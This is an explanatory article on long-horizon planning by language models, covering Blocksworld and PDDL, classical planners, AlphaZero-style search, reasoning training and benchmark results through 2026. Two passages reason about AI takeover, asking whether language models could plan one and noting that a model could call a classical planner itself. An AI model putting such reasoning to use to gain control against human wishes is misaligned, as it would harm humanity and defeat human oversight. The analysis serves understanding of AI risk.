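# Long-horizon strategic planning by language models, and how far reasoning training has removed its limits

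## What planning, search and reasoning training are

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers have written planning programs since the early 1960s. Developers trained language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to continue text, and people then began asking them for plans. Until 2024 the plans were mostly poor, even for small puzzles with toy blocks. Since then developers have trained language models in a new way, with reinforcement learning (training that makes actions more likely when they led to reward), and results have improved a great deal on some planning tests and much less on others.

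### A planning task, worked through

A state is a list of everything that is true of a small world at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Taking the action adds the facts it makes true to the state, removes those it makes false and leaves the rest unchanged. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, defines a planning task as a triple, P = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where the domain D holds the possible facts and actions, I is the starting state and G is the goal. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

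The standard toy example is Blocksworld. A hand moves blocks around a table, one at a time, and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. In one problem with three blocks, A and B start on the table and C starts on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The puzzle has a catch, which Gerald Sussman pointed out in the 1970s. The goal has two halves, and going straight for either one spoils the other. If the hand clears A and puts it on B, then B cannot move until A comes off again. If it puts B on C at once, A ends up at the bottom of the pile. A working plan has to weave the two halves together, and the shortest one takes six actions:

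| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A and B on the table |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C in the hand; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B in the hand; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A in the hand; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

Planning researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. One file gives the rules of the domain, and another gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The first step of the plan above uses an action that looks like this in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), apart from the names of the variables and the order of the facts:

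```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top ?below)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?top) (on ?top ?below))
  :effect (and (holding ?top) (clear ?below)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?top))
               (not (on ?top ?below))))
```

With C as `?top` and A as `?below`, the action is possible in the starting state because the hand is empty, nothing is on C, and C is on A. Afterwards the hand holds C, A is clear, and the three facts marked `not` are no longer in the list.

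The words in this notation can be changed without changing the task. The same researchers also wrote a version in which "unstack" became "feast", "on" became "craves" and "clear" became "province". This makes no difference to a program that only follows the rules, but the task becomes much stranger for anyone who relies on knowing what people do with blocks. Testers of language models often use such obfuscated tasks, with misleading words or random strings for names, because they help to show whether a model is reasoning from the rules or recalling familiar material.

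Because the rules are explicit, a simple program called a verifier can also check any proposed plan by running through it one action at a time. Checking a plan is far easier than finding one, and much of the later argument about language models depends on that difference.

### Search, with and without an opponent

Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, few enough to list on paper, but ten blocks have about 59 million. A program that plans for ten blocks therefore needs a way to search only the arrangements that are likely to be part of a plan.

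A classical planner is a program that solves formally described tasks by search. It generates possible action sequences, evaluates them and chooses among them before any action is carried out. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes one of the best known planners, which won the main non-optimising track at the 2004 planning competition. Fast Downward searches forward from the starting state. It works out which actions are possible and which states they lead to, then repeats this from one of those states until it reaches the goal. It chooses which state to examine next using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal.

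Fast Downward can make such an estimate without any knowledge about blocks by using the FF heuristic, which ignores everything that an action makes false, as *Towards Learning Foundation Models for Heuristic Functions to Solve Pathfinding Problems* (2024) explains. In this simplified version of the three-block puzzle, the hand still counts as empty while it holds a block, so C never has to be put down on the table, and the heuristic estimates five actions to the goal instead of the actual six.

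That small error matters on the very first move. Only two actions are possible at the start. Lifting B brings the estimate down to four, while lifting C leaves it at five. A planner that always follows the lowest estimate will try B, which is the wrong choice. It can then put B on C, where the estimate still reads four, but the only thing to do from there is to lift B off again. At this point the planner returns to the branch it had set aside, lifts C, and finds the six-step plan from there. The detour costs a little computing time and nothing else, since no real block has moved. (It is not always so cheap. Planning belongs to a class of problems, PSPACE-complete in the jargon, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and Helmert notes that this remains true even of tasks that split neatly into subtasks.)

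Board games need a different kind of search, because an opponent chooses every second move. The best-known example is DeepMind's program AlphaZero, presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its neural network takes in a position and outputs an expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and a probability for each possible move. The program uses these to search a tree of continuations. It follows a line of promising moves for both sides until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, uses the network to estimate the result there, and updates its evaluation of the moves that led to that position. After many such passes it plays the move that did best in the search, waits for the reply, and searches again. The move probabilities reduce the number of moves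 it explores from each position, and the expected results let it evaluate a line without playing it to the end.

The network starts untrained and improves through self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself. It learns from the results of each game and the moves chosen by search. The improved network makes the next search better, which produces better games to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero needed about 44 million games, played over about nine hours, to beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program.

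A classical planner derives its estimate from the written rules, without training, and produces a complete plan. AlphaZero learns its estimate from experience and chooses one move at a time, because a fixed list of moves would fail once the opponent made an unexpected move. Both depend on a simulator, a program that computes the result of an action. In chess and Blocksworld, the rules give the exact result of every action, so they serve as a perfect simulator.

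### From next-token prediction to reasoning models

Developers train a language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This procedure has no built-in step that lists possible states, compares branches or checks preconditions. A model can do these things only if training happened to produce the ability.

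*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* prints an instructive failure by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The prompt contained a solved example: block b stood on block c, the goal was c on b, and the solution was to unstack b, put it down, pick up c and stack it on b. In the new problem a stood on b, d stood on c, and the goal was c on a. GPT-4 answered: unstack a, put it down, pick up c, stack it on a. That has exactly the shape of the example. It fails at the third action, because d is still sitting on c. One case cannot settle why the model went wrong, but it does show how a text can look like a plan in every line and still not be one. (People slip too. When the same researchers gave planning problems to 50 human participants, 11 of them produced plans that could not be carried out.)

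One early remedy was to have the model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the earlier steps, so the text serves as a kind of working memory. At first, users prompted this behaviour with phrases such as "Let's think step by step" or with worked examples.

The larger change came when developers began to train the chain of thought itself. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its model o1. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes the method only in outline, as large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. It reports that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each question. On AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for school students, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt each, compared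 with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's previous model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Its researchers started with an ordinary language model and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each question, writing out its reasoning before its answer. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and some reward for putting the reasoning in the required format, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

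The training then compares the 16 attempts with each other. Each one receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, the other 12 score 0, and the format reward is the same for all. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change in one update. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

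DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds, with 32 questions in each. The average score on the 2024 AIME went from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought also grew longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and they began to include checks of earlier steps and attempts at other approaches. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. The output of this first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain, so DeepSeek put the released version, R1, through further rounds of training on readable examples and on what people prefer.

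A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. This can resemble search, as when the model tries one approach, finds a fault in it and tries another. But no separate program keeps track of the alternatives, and nothing guarantees that the model will notice its mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning creates new abilities and how much it draws out those the original model already had.

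### Strategic planning and the meanings of "horizon"

DeepSeek based its rewards on answers that a program could mark right or wrong. Much of what people call planning outside puzzles has no such program to check it, and it also differs from Blocksworld in other ways.

In Blocksworld, the only harm from a bad action is the extra work of reversing it. Many other actions cannot be reversed, even in some formal puzzles. In Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A planner with a good simulator can discover that an action is irreversible before taking it, but someone acting in the real world without a simulator may find out only afterwards.

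When information is hidden, as in poker, a plan has to work tolerably well across several possible states of the game, and some actions may be worth taking mainly for what they reveal. Delayed feedback makes it hard to learn from mistakes. A company that cuts its prices in March may not know until autumn whether that was wise, and by then its other decisions will also have affected the results. Opponents respond to what a player does, so a plan must include an answer to each likely reply, and the opponents may be planning or bluffing too.

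From here on, strategic planning means planning with hidden information, delayed results and other actors who respond. Irreversible moves make mistakes more serious. A task may have only some of these features. Chess has an opponent and irreversible moves but no hidden information, which is partly why programs mastered it through search.

A task's "horizon" is how far it extends, but the term causes confusion because people measure it in at least three units. One is the number of steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI reasoning model, produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator taking passengers to their floors. Another is the time a skilled human would need. A software repair that would take an experienced programmer four hours has a four-hour horizon, even if a model finishes it in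 ten minutes. A third is simulated time. A model that runs an imaginary shop through a year of trading has a one-year horizon, even if the computer finishes in an afternoon.

Steps, hours of work and simulated time cannot be converted into one another, so a record on one of these scales is weak evidence about the others. An elevator plan can have very many steps that repeat one simple routine, while a four-hour repair may take few actions but a lot of understanding. A simulated year might require only a handful of decisions each week, yet an early mistake can harm everything that follows.

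The distinction matters for arguments about takeover, meaning an AI system or group of systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. A takeover attempt would presumably require difficult strategic planning, with people responding to each move, much information hidden, and some moves irreversible. Suppose language models persuade people well but plan poorly, as their record on puzzles up to 2024 suggested. Then a language model might persuade people during a takeover, but the plan would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from an AI that searches as AlphaZero does or one trained by reinforcement learning on long strategic tasks. If reasoning training has already given language models the planning ability they lacked, or will do so as it continues, a takeover would not need a second kind of AI.

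## The view that language models need an external planner

The best-known case against language models as planners comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also built PlanBench. Kambhampati is a specialist in planning algorithms and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) claimed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a language model cannot reliably produce or check plans on its own. They also thought language models were an excellent source of guesses, so long as some other program checked each guess before anyone acted on it.

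### Approximate retrieval

Language models are trained on much of the web, including an enormous number of recipes, itineraries and worked puzzles. Kambhampati's group argues that when someone asks a model for a plan, it produces something close to these examples, a process they call approximate retrieval. The result looks like a plan, whether or not anyone could carry it out.

They also argue that a model that must answer with a bare yes or no cannot, in general, work out whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms. Working this out can take any amount of effort, but the model spends the same time on hard cases as on easy ones. One objection is that a chain of thought gives the model more time on harder problems. Kambhampati and his co-authors replied in a footnote that this amounts to changing the prompt or the training. That was a fair answer in February 2024, when users had to prompt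 a model to write out intermediate steps. It is much weaker for reasoning models, which have been trained to write them.

They also argue that knowing about actions is different from fitting them together. Someone who asks for a wedding plan mostly wants the knowledge (book the hall, order the flowers) and will sort out the clashes herself. The three-block puzzle is hard only because the two halves of its goal clash. The group found that models guessed workable plans more often when it relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with each other. It also reviewed published claims that language models could plan, and concluded that many relied on tasks with few such clashes, or on a person who kept prompting until the plan was correct.

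Checking an answer is easier than finding one, but this helps a model only if it actually carries out the check. The group tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. GPT-4 did worse when it criticised and revised its own answers than when it gave its first one. It passed over correct colourings because it failed to recognise them, and ended on wrong ones.

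### The generate-and-check loop

The group's remedy, LLM-Modulo, puts the model in a loop with outside checkers:

1. A person states the problem, and the model may help to fill in missing details. Experts have already written down the rules of the domain, perhaps from the model's draft.
2. The model guesses a complete plan.
3. The model translates the plan into whatever format each checker needs.
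4. The checkers examine it. Hard checkers test correctness. For a PDDL task this can be a verifier called VAL, and other hard checkers might test a budget or a timetable. Soft checkers judge matters such as style, and these may be language models themselves.
5. If a hard checker objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt. The feedback can be a bare "try again", a single error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair.
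6. The model guesses again, and the loop continues until every hard checker accepts the plan or the rounds run out.

Any plan that leaves the loop is valid under the checkers' rules, but the loop may never produce one, since that depends on the model eventually guessing a good plan. The designers kept people out of the inner loop because they were worried about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

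In tests from 2023, with VAL as the checker, Kambhampati and colleagues reached 82% within 15 rounds on a subset of Blocksworld problems and 70% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages. They reached only about 10% on obfuscated Blocksworld, where the names are changed. The new names did not affect VAL, but they made the model's guesses much worse, and repeated checking could not make up for that.

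In a separate travel-planning test, the loop raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score about sixfold from a baseline of only 0.7%.

The group agrees that a classical planner is far more efficient when it can handle the problem. It argues for the loop on problems that nobody can fully specify in PDDL. Its example is NASA mission planning, where various specialists review a plan from their own perspectives and can say only that they have no objection to it.

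Evidence from outside the group is mixed. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) tested 16 planners of the LLM-Modulo type on robot problems that require choosing both actions and physical movements. They solved many unfamiliar problems but did not match planners that don't use language models, and limits on time or tokens widened the gap. This result supports the need for an external planner more than it supports the LLM-Modulo loop. By contrast, *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that AoT+, a prompting method in which the model writes a detailed trace and keeps track of the state without an outside verifier, beat LLM-Modulo, most clearly in Logistics.

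In a simpler division of labour, the model writes the PDDL and a classical planner does all the planning. Kambhampati's group considers this a waste of what the model knows. *SokoBench* (2026) tried it with reasoning models on Sokoban puzzles. The model described the puzzle, a parser reported any errors, and a planner such as Fast Downward found the solution. This was considerably slower than letting the reasoning model work alone.

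### PlanBench before and after o1

PlanBench was the group's main evidence. It generates problems automatically, translates them from PDDL into English with templates, and translates the model's answer back into PDDL for a verifier to check. Valmeekam and colleagues included eight kinds of test, such as finding an optimal plan, predicting a plan's effects and repairing a plan after an unexpected change. To compare new models, the group repeatedly used the same 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need between 2 and 16 steps.

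The same 600 problems also exist in an obfuscated version, called Mystery Blocksworld. In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released o1-preview, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared it with ten models that had no reasoning training. ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model.) The scores are now history, since developers have replaced all of these models:

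| Test, September 2024 | Best model without reasoning training | o1-preview | o1-preview's average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 600 problems | 62.6% | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| The same problems with misleading words | 4.3% | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| The same problems with random strings | 0% | 37.3% | 111 seconds |
| 110 problems needing at least 20 steps | not reported | 23.63% | not reported |
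| 100 unsolvable problems, share recognised | about 0% | 27% | not reported |

Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, which scored the 62.6%, solved only 5 of the 600 obfuscated problems without an example to follow. Familiar words help people too, so a drop under obfuscation does not by itself prove retrieval. But GPT-4 still solved only 10% when given a full key for translating the strange words back into blocks and tables. GPT-4 does this translation well and often solves the original puzzle, so it should have done better if it could combine the two.

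The results for o1-preview are harder to reconcile with either view. It solved more than half of the problems on which every earlier model had failed. It also solved over a third of the problems whose names were replaced with new random strings, which it could not have seen in training. But its score fell when the names changed, which would not happen to a planner that worked purely from the rules.

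Length hurt it as well. The 110 longer problems used ordinary block names, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, and most of its successes needed fewer than 28. The researchers noted that this early version seemed to have a cap on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered its score. (GPT-5's far longer elevator plan, a year later, shows how little such a figure says about later models.)

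The researchers made some problems unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to the goal. In 54% of these cases o1-preview produced a full plan anyway, and in another 19% it returned an empty one without explanation. It sometimes defended wrong answers, in one case arguing that block a was "on" block c because a was on b and b was on c. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

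Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version, in an average of 0.265 seconds, on a personal computer at almost no cost. For o1-preview the bill was $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. It took about 150 times as long as Fast Downward on the plain version and about 420 times as long on the random strings. (A follow-up the next month gives Fast Downward's time as 0.12 seconds, which makes the gap wider still.)

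### From "can't plan" to doubts about guarantees

The follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), gave o1-preview up to ten rounds with a verifier on the hardest tests. Its score on the long Blocksworld problems rose from about 24% to 98.2% within seven rounds, while the cost rose from $52 to $139. Its score on Sokoban rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. The smaller o1-mini reached only 10% on the same long Blocksworld problems, so success still depended heavily on the quality of the plans the model proposed.

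By then the group no longer described the newest models as mere retrievers. It called o1 an approximate reasoner, and now objected to its cost and to the lack of any guarantee that its answers were right. The objection to cost soon weakened. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, reported that DeepSeek's R1 solved 97% of the plain problems and 42.6% of the obfuscated ones for $2.07 per 100 problems, about a twentieth of o1-preview's price. Classical planners were still much cheaper, but a reasoning model no longer cost much more than GPT-4 had.

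In the 2025 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues also propose that reasoning training works by compiling the verifier's signal into the model, so that it guesses correctly more often with no verifier present. If so, reasoning training moves the generate-and-check loop into the training stage, and the model's skill should fade on problems larger than those its training prepared it for.

Researchers who hold this view also doubt that the chain of thought records reasoning. They examined small models trained on the written traces of real search programs. Many of the traces these models produced broke the rules of the search they were imitating, and some of those still ended in the right answer. A reasoning model's statement that it is trying another branch is therefore weak evidence that it is carrying out a search.

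In July 2026 Kambhampati still used the phrase "approximate retrieval". He told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), that reasoning models are "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He did not deny their achievements, which by then included an OpenAI model solving a famous open problem in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model had reasoned as a person would, without a program to check its proof. Bubeck also dismissed some well-known negative results from Apple researchers as a quirk of models that are now obsolete.

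Kambhampati's present view is more defensible than the claim that language models "cannot plan", but harder to test. If a model succeeds on longer problems, he can say that training has compiled more of the verifier's signal into it. A model that was trained only on short problems but solved very long ones of an unfamiliar kind would be strong evidence against his view. Outsiders can seldom check for this because the companies do not publish their training data.

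The need for an external planner would hinder a takeover less than it might seem, because developers already surround models with ordinary software that checks their output, and a model that can run programs could call Fast Downward itself. The harder problem is that nobody can write the PDDL for a contest with governments and companies, so a model planning one would have no sound verifier. People manage to plan wars and elections without one, so its absence does not rule out a successful plan, although it does make irreversible moves riskier for whoever makes them.

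### LeCun's argument for a learned model of the world

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different objection. He thinks a planner needs to predict what its actions will do, and that learning to predict text is a poor way to acquire that ability. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an alternative system in which one part proposes a sequence of actions, a learned "world model" predicts the states that would follow, and another part scores those states. The system adjusts the actions until the predicted result is good, takes the first one or the first few, observes what happened and plans again.

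This is search with a simulator, as in AlphaZero, except that the system has to learn the simulator from experience. LeCun wants the system to learn largely from observation, such as video, and to predict an abstract summary of the next state rather than every visual detail. A language model with a sound checker would satisfy Kambhampati but not LeCun, because someone has to supply the checker's rules, and no one has written them down for most real-world situations.

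Language models learn some of how actions change the world. Kambhampati's group relies on this knowledge when it asks models to draft the preconditions and effects of actions in a new domain, though it wants experts to correct the drafts. PlanBench cannot measure how far this knowledge goes, because every prompt begins with a complete statement of the rules. LeCun's objection is more relevant to tasks such as running a company, where the model has to work out for itself what a price cut will do.

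## The view that reasoning training closed the gap

When a prompt states all the rules of a task, the best reasoning models now solve about as many hard planning problems as programs written only for planning. The main evidence is a study that exists in two versions. The first, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, November 2025), compared three reasoning models with LAMA, a classical planner that builds on Fast Downward, and found that GPT-5 matched LAMA. The 2026 revision, more boldly titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, adds older and newer models and stronger planners.

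### A test from the planning competition

The tasks follow the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which programs can train on small examples of a domain before they are tested on large ones. Corrêa and colleagues took eight of its domains and generated 45 new tasks for each, 360 in all. Many are far larger than anything in PlanBench. The Blocksworld tasks have 5 to 477 blocks, while the 600 problems that Kambhampati's group kept reusing have 3 to 5.

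Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. The verifier VAL checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which does not write a long chain of thought before it answers, in April 2025, and GPT-5 followed only four months later. The table shows how the reasoning models compare with two of the planners (the scores for R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are from the first version of the study):

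| | Standard tasks solved, of 360 | Obfuscated tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The first version used LAMA as its only planner for comparison, so GPT-5 looked better than it would have against the best planner available. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest planner in the revision, solved 29 more tasks than GPT-5. By then Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 11 more than Scorpion Maidu. Because each model had one attempt per task, luck could explain part of that 11-task lead, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90-task lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

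### Where the models win and where they lose

| Domain | Task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro against Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 | ahead |
| Childsnack | Make sandwiches for children, some with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 | ahead |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 | ahead |
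| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor with robots | 10 | 10 | 3 | ahead |
| Transport | Deliver packages over a road network | 33 | 27 | 21 | behind |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 | behind |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 | behind |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with several vehicles | 34 | 14 | 10 | behind |

GPT-5 nearly tied with LAMA overall because large differences between domains cancelled out. It solved 50 more tasks than LAMA in Spanner and Childsnack, and 49 fewer in five other domains. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Scorpion Maidu overall, but it solved 45 more tasks in the top four domains of the table and 34 fewer in the bottom four.

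Spanner suggests what separates the two groups. A worker walks along a one-way path towards a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. A person sees at once that the worker should pick up every spanner on the way, but a planner that relies on the FF heuristic can easily miss this. The heuristic simplifies the puzzle so that spanners never wear out, which makes one seem enough for all the nuts. By the time the shortage becomes clear, the worker cannot go back. LAMA, which uses this heuristic along with others, solved 15 of the 45 tasks. GPT-5 solved all 45, which had up to 474 spanners.

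The other three domains where Gemini gained also each have a simple routine that works at any size. In Childsnack, the cook should make the allergic children's sandwiches first, before the safe ingredients run out. In Blocksworld, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. The Floortile robots cannot cross wet paint, so they have to back away as they paint. A program without the routine may search through a vast number of bad orderings before it finds a good one.

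Miconic can also be solved with a simple routine, since the elevator can carry passengers one at a time. But LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks, so a model could at best tie, and some of the plans run to more than a thousand steps, where a single mistake can invalidate the whole plan. Transport, Rovers and Sokoban have no such short routine, because each task has its own map and a planner has to find routes through it while keeping track of several vehicles or boxes.

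The pattern suggests that reasoning models are good at finding a routine and following it accurately for a long time, but less good at comparing many alternatives when there is no routine. Eight domains are too few to prove this. It would fit Kambhampati's idea that training has compiled a checker's signal into the model, and also how people plan, since a person would rearrange 400 blocks by following a routine rather than by searching.

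### Whether the models work from the rules

Replacing the names in a task with random strings hurts the newest models much less. R1 solved 64 fewer tasks when they were obfuscated this way, and none in Floortile or Sokoban. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14 fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the obfuscated versions of Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport, although some of that may be chance. But it wrote many more reasoning tokens on obfuscated tasks, which suggests that the strange names still made them harder.

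However, obfuscation has become a less informative test because Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognises a disguised domain. For example, an action that requires an empty hand and an object with nothing on top of it, and that leaves the object in the hand, is "lift", whatever its name in the file. A model that recognises this can then use what it learned about blocks in training.

Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks to guard against memorised answers, though they could not guarantee that none of these existed online. A model is therefore unlikely to have copied a plan, but it could still have used memorised routines, because the domains have been public for years. Recognising a domain from its structure alone is still an achievement, given how badly GPT-4 did even with a key to the changed names. Newly invented domains would test reasoning from the rules better than any renaming of existing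 ones.

### Short plans and cheap plans

Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, whatever its length, and treated optimal planning as outside their question, so a model could score well with needlessly long plans. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied optimality in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, testing the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld.

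They designed most of their problems so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. No two of the blocks needed for the goal stand in the same tower. Every block on top of a needed block must go to the table, which takes two actions, and each needed block after the first takes two more to put in place:

shortest plan = 2 × (blocks to clear away) + 2 × (needed blocks − 1)

In the smallest combined problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks stand on block 3 and three on block 16. Gemini found the shortest plan, which has 22 actions, two for each of those ten blocks and two for block 3.

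On 33 problems in which the number of towers, their height and the number of needed blocks all grew together, Gemini found the shortest plan 16 times. LAMA solved seven, and an optimal planner, which accepts only the shortest plan, solved none. When the researchers rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph with no mention of blocks, Gemini still found the shortest plan 14 times. Its chain of thought grew by about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, as one would expect if it traced the towers one after another.

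Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini tracks the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", but in their results it produced a valid plan for only 14 of 43 problems with up to 207 towers, and the shortest plan for nine.

The comparison was also hard on the planners, which had 60 seconds per problem. With 30 minutes in the other study, LAMA solved 28 Blocksworld tasks and found one plan of 1,194 steps. (Bohnet and colleagues credit the language models with plans of that length for up to 477 blocks. In the study they cite, 477 blocks is the size of the largest task, and the 1,194-step plan is LAMA's.)

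The problems also suit a model that works through one tower at a time, because clearing one tower never interferes with clearing another. When the researchers put two needed blocks in each tower, so that a good plan had to switch back and forth between towers, Gemini found the shortest plan on only five of 50 problems. It found valid plans for another 13, most of them 25–35% longer than necessary. LAMA solved only ten problems, but it also found the shortest plan on five, including two where Gemini's plan was too long. So Gemini could plan for more towers than LAMA could in a minute, but on these problems it was no better at finding the shortest plan.

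Corrêa and colleagues concede that language models are orders of magnitude less efficient than planners, and they do not claim that models can replace planners. LAMA ran on one processor core, while R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics memory. Their first set of experiments still cost only about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for R1. The inefficiency matters to a company that plans deliveries all day, but hardly matters to anyone who needs one good plan for something important, and it has little bearing on whether a language model can plan.

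### Tests with other domains and models

Goebel and Zips (2025) reported a much less favourable result in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, published two months before the first version. They gave nine language models 93 problems from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its "thinking" mode, each solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, with ten minutes per problem, solved 97.85%.

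The averages combine very different scores across domains. Both models solved every Blocksworld and elevator problem. But in Barman, where a robot bartender has to clean each glass before refilling it, o1 solved four of 14 problems and Claude solved one. In Tidybot, where robots clear up a house and objects block each other's way, each model solved one of 19.

The models in this study were older than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may explain much of the difference, and the choice of domains could explain some of it. The eight domains that Corrêa and colleagues used do not include Barman or Tidybot, so we cannot learn from their results whether newer models have overcome the difficulties that Goebel and Zips found there. Testing the newer models on these two domains would be easy, and we would learn a good deal about how general the improvement is.

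Results from later models are mixed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025, since extended to newer models) tests a pipeline of agents built around PDDL on four sets of problems from PlanBench, two of them with disguised names. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems with or without the pipeline, so outside help could add almost nothing. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the pipeline, which also raised the small GPT-5-mini's score from 76.6% to 91.6%. OpenAI's models can run with more or less reasoning, so a low setting might partly explain GPT-5.4's weak result alone.

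*SokoBench* presents evidence against this view from very simple Sokoban puzzles, in which the player only has to push one box to the far end of a straight corridor. GPT-5, R1 and a smaller OpenAI model became unreliable once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. GPT-5 can plan 1,729 steps for an elevator, so it seems unlikely that it cannot plan to push a box repeatedly in one direction. The corridor was drawn with text characters, so the models had to count spaces correctly, and the researchers suspect that they miscounted. A PDDL file names every location, so a model reading one does not have to count. The failures in *SokoBench* may therefore have little to do with choosing actions.

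### How much of the gain comes from reasoning training

The rise from GPT-4.1's 20 tasks to GPT-5's 205 cannot be attributed to reasoning training alone, because OpenAI may also have changed the data, the size of the model and other things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a narrower comparison, because it can answer with or without its thinking mode. Goebel and Zips found that thinking raised its score only from 54 to 59 of the 93 problems, with most of the gain in Blocksworld. But this comparison measures what a long chain of thought adds to a model that has already had reasoning training. A clean experiment would train one of two copies of a base model to reason, then give both the same planning tasks.

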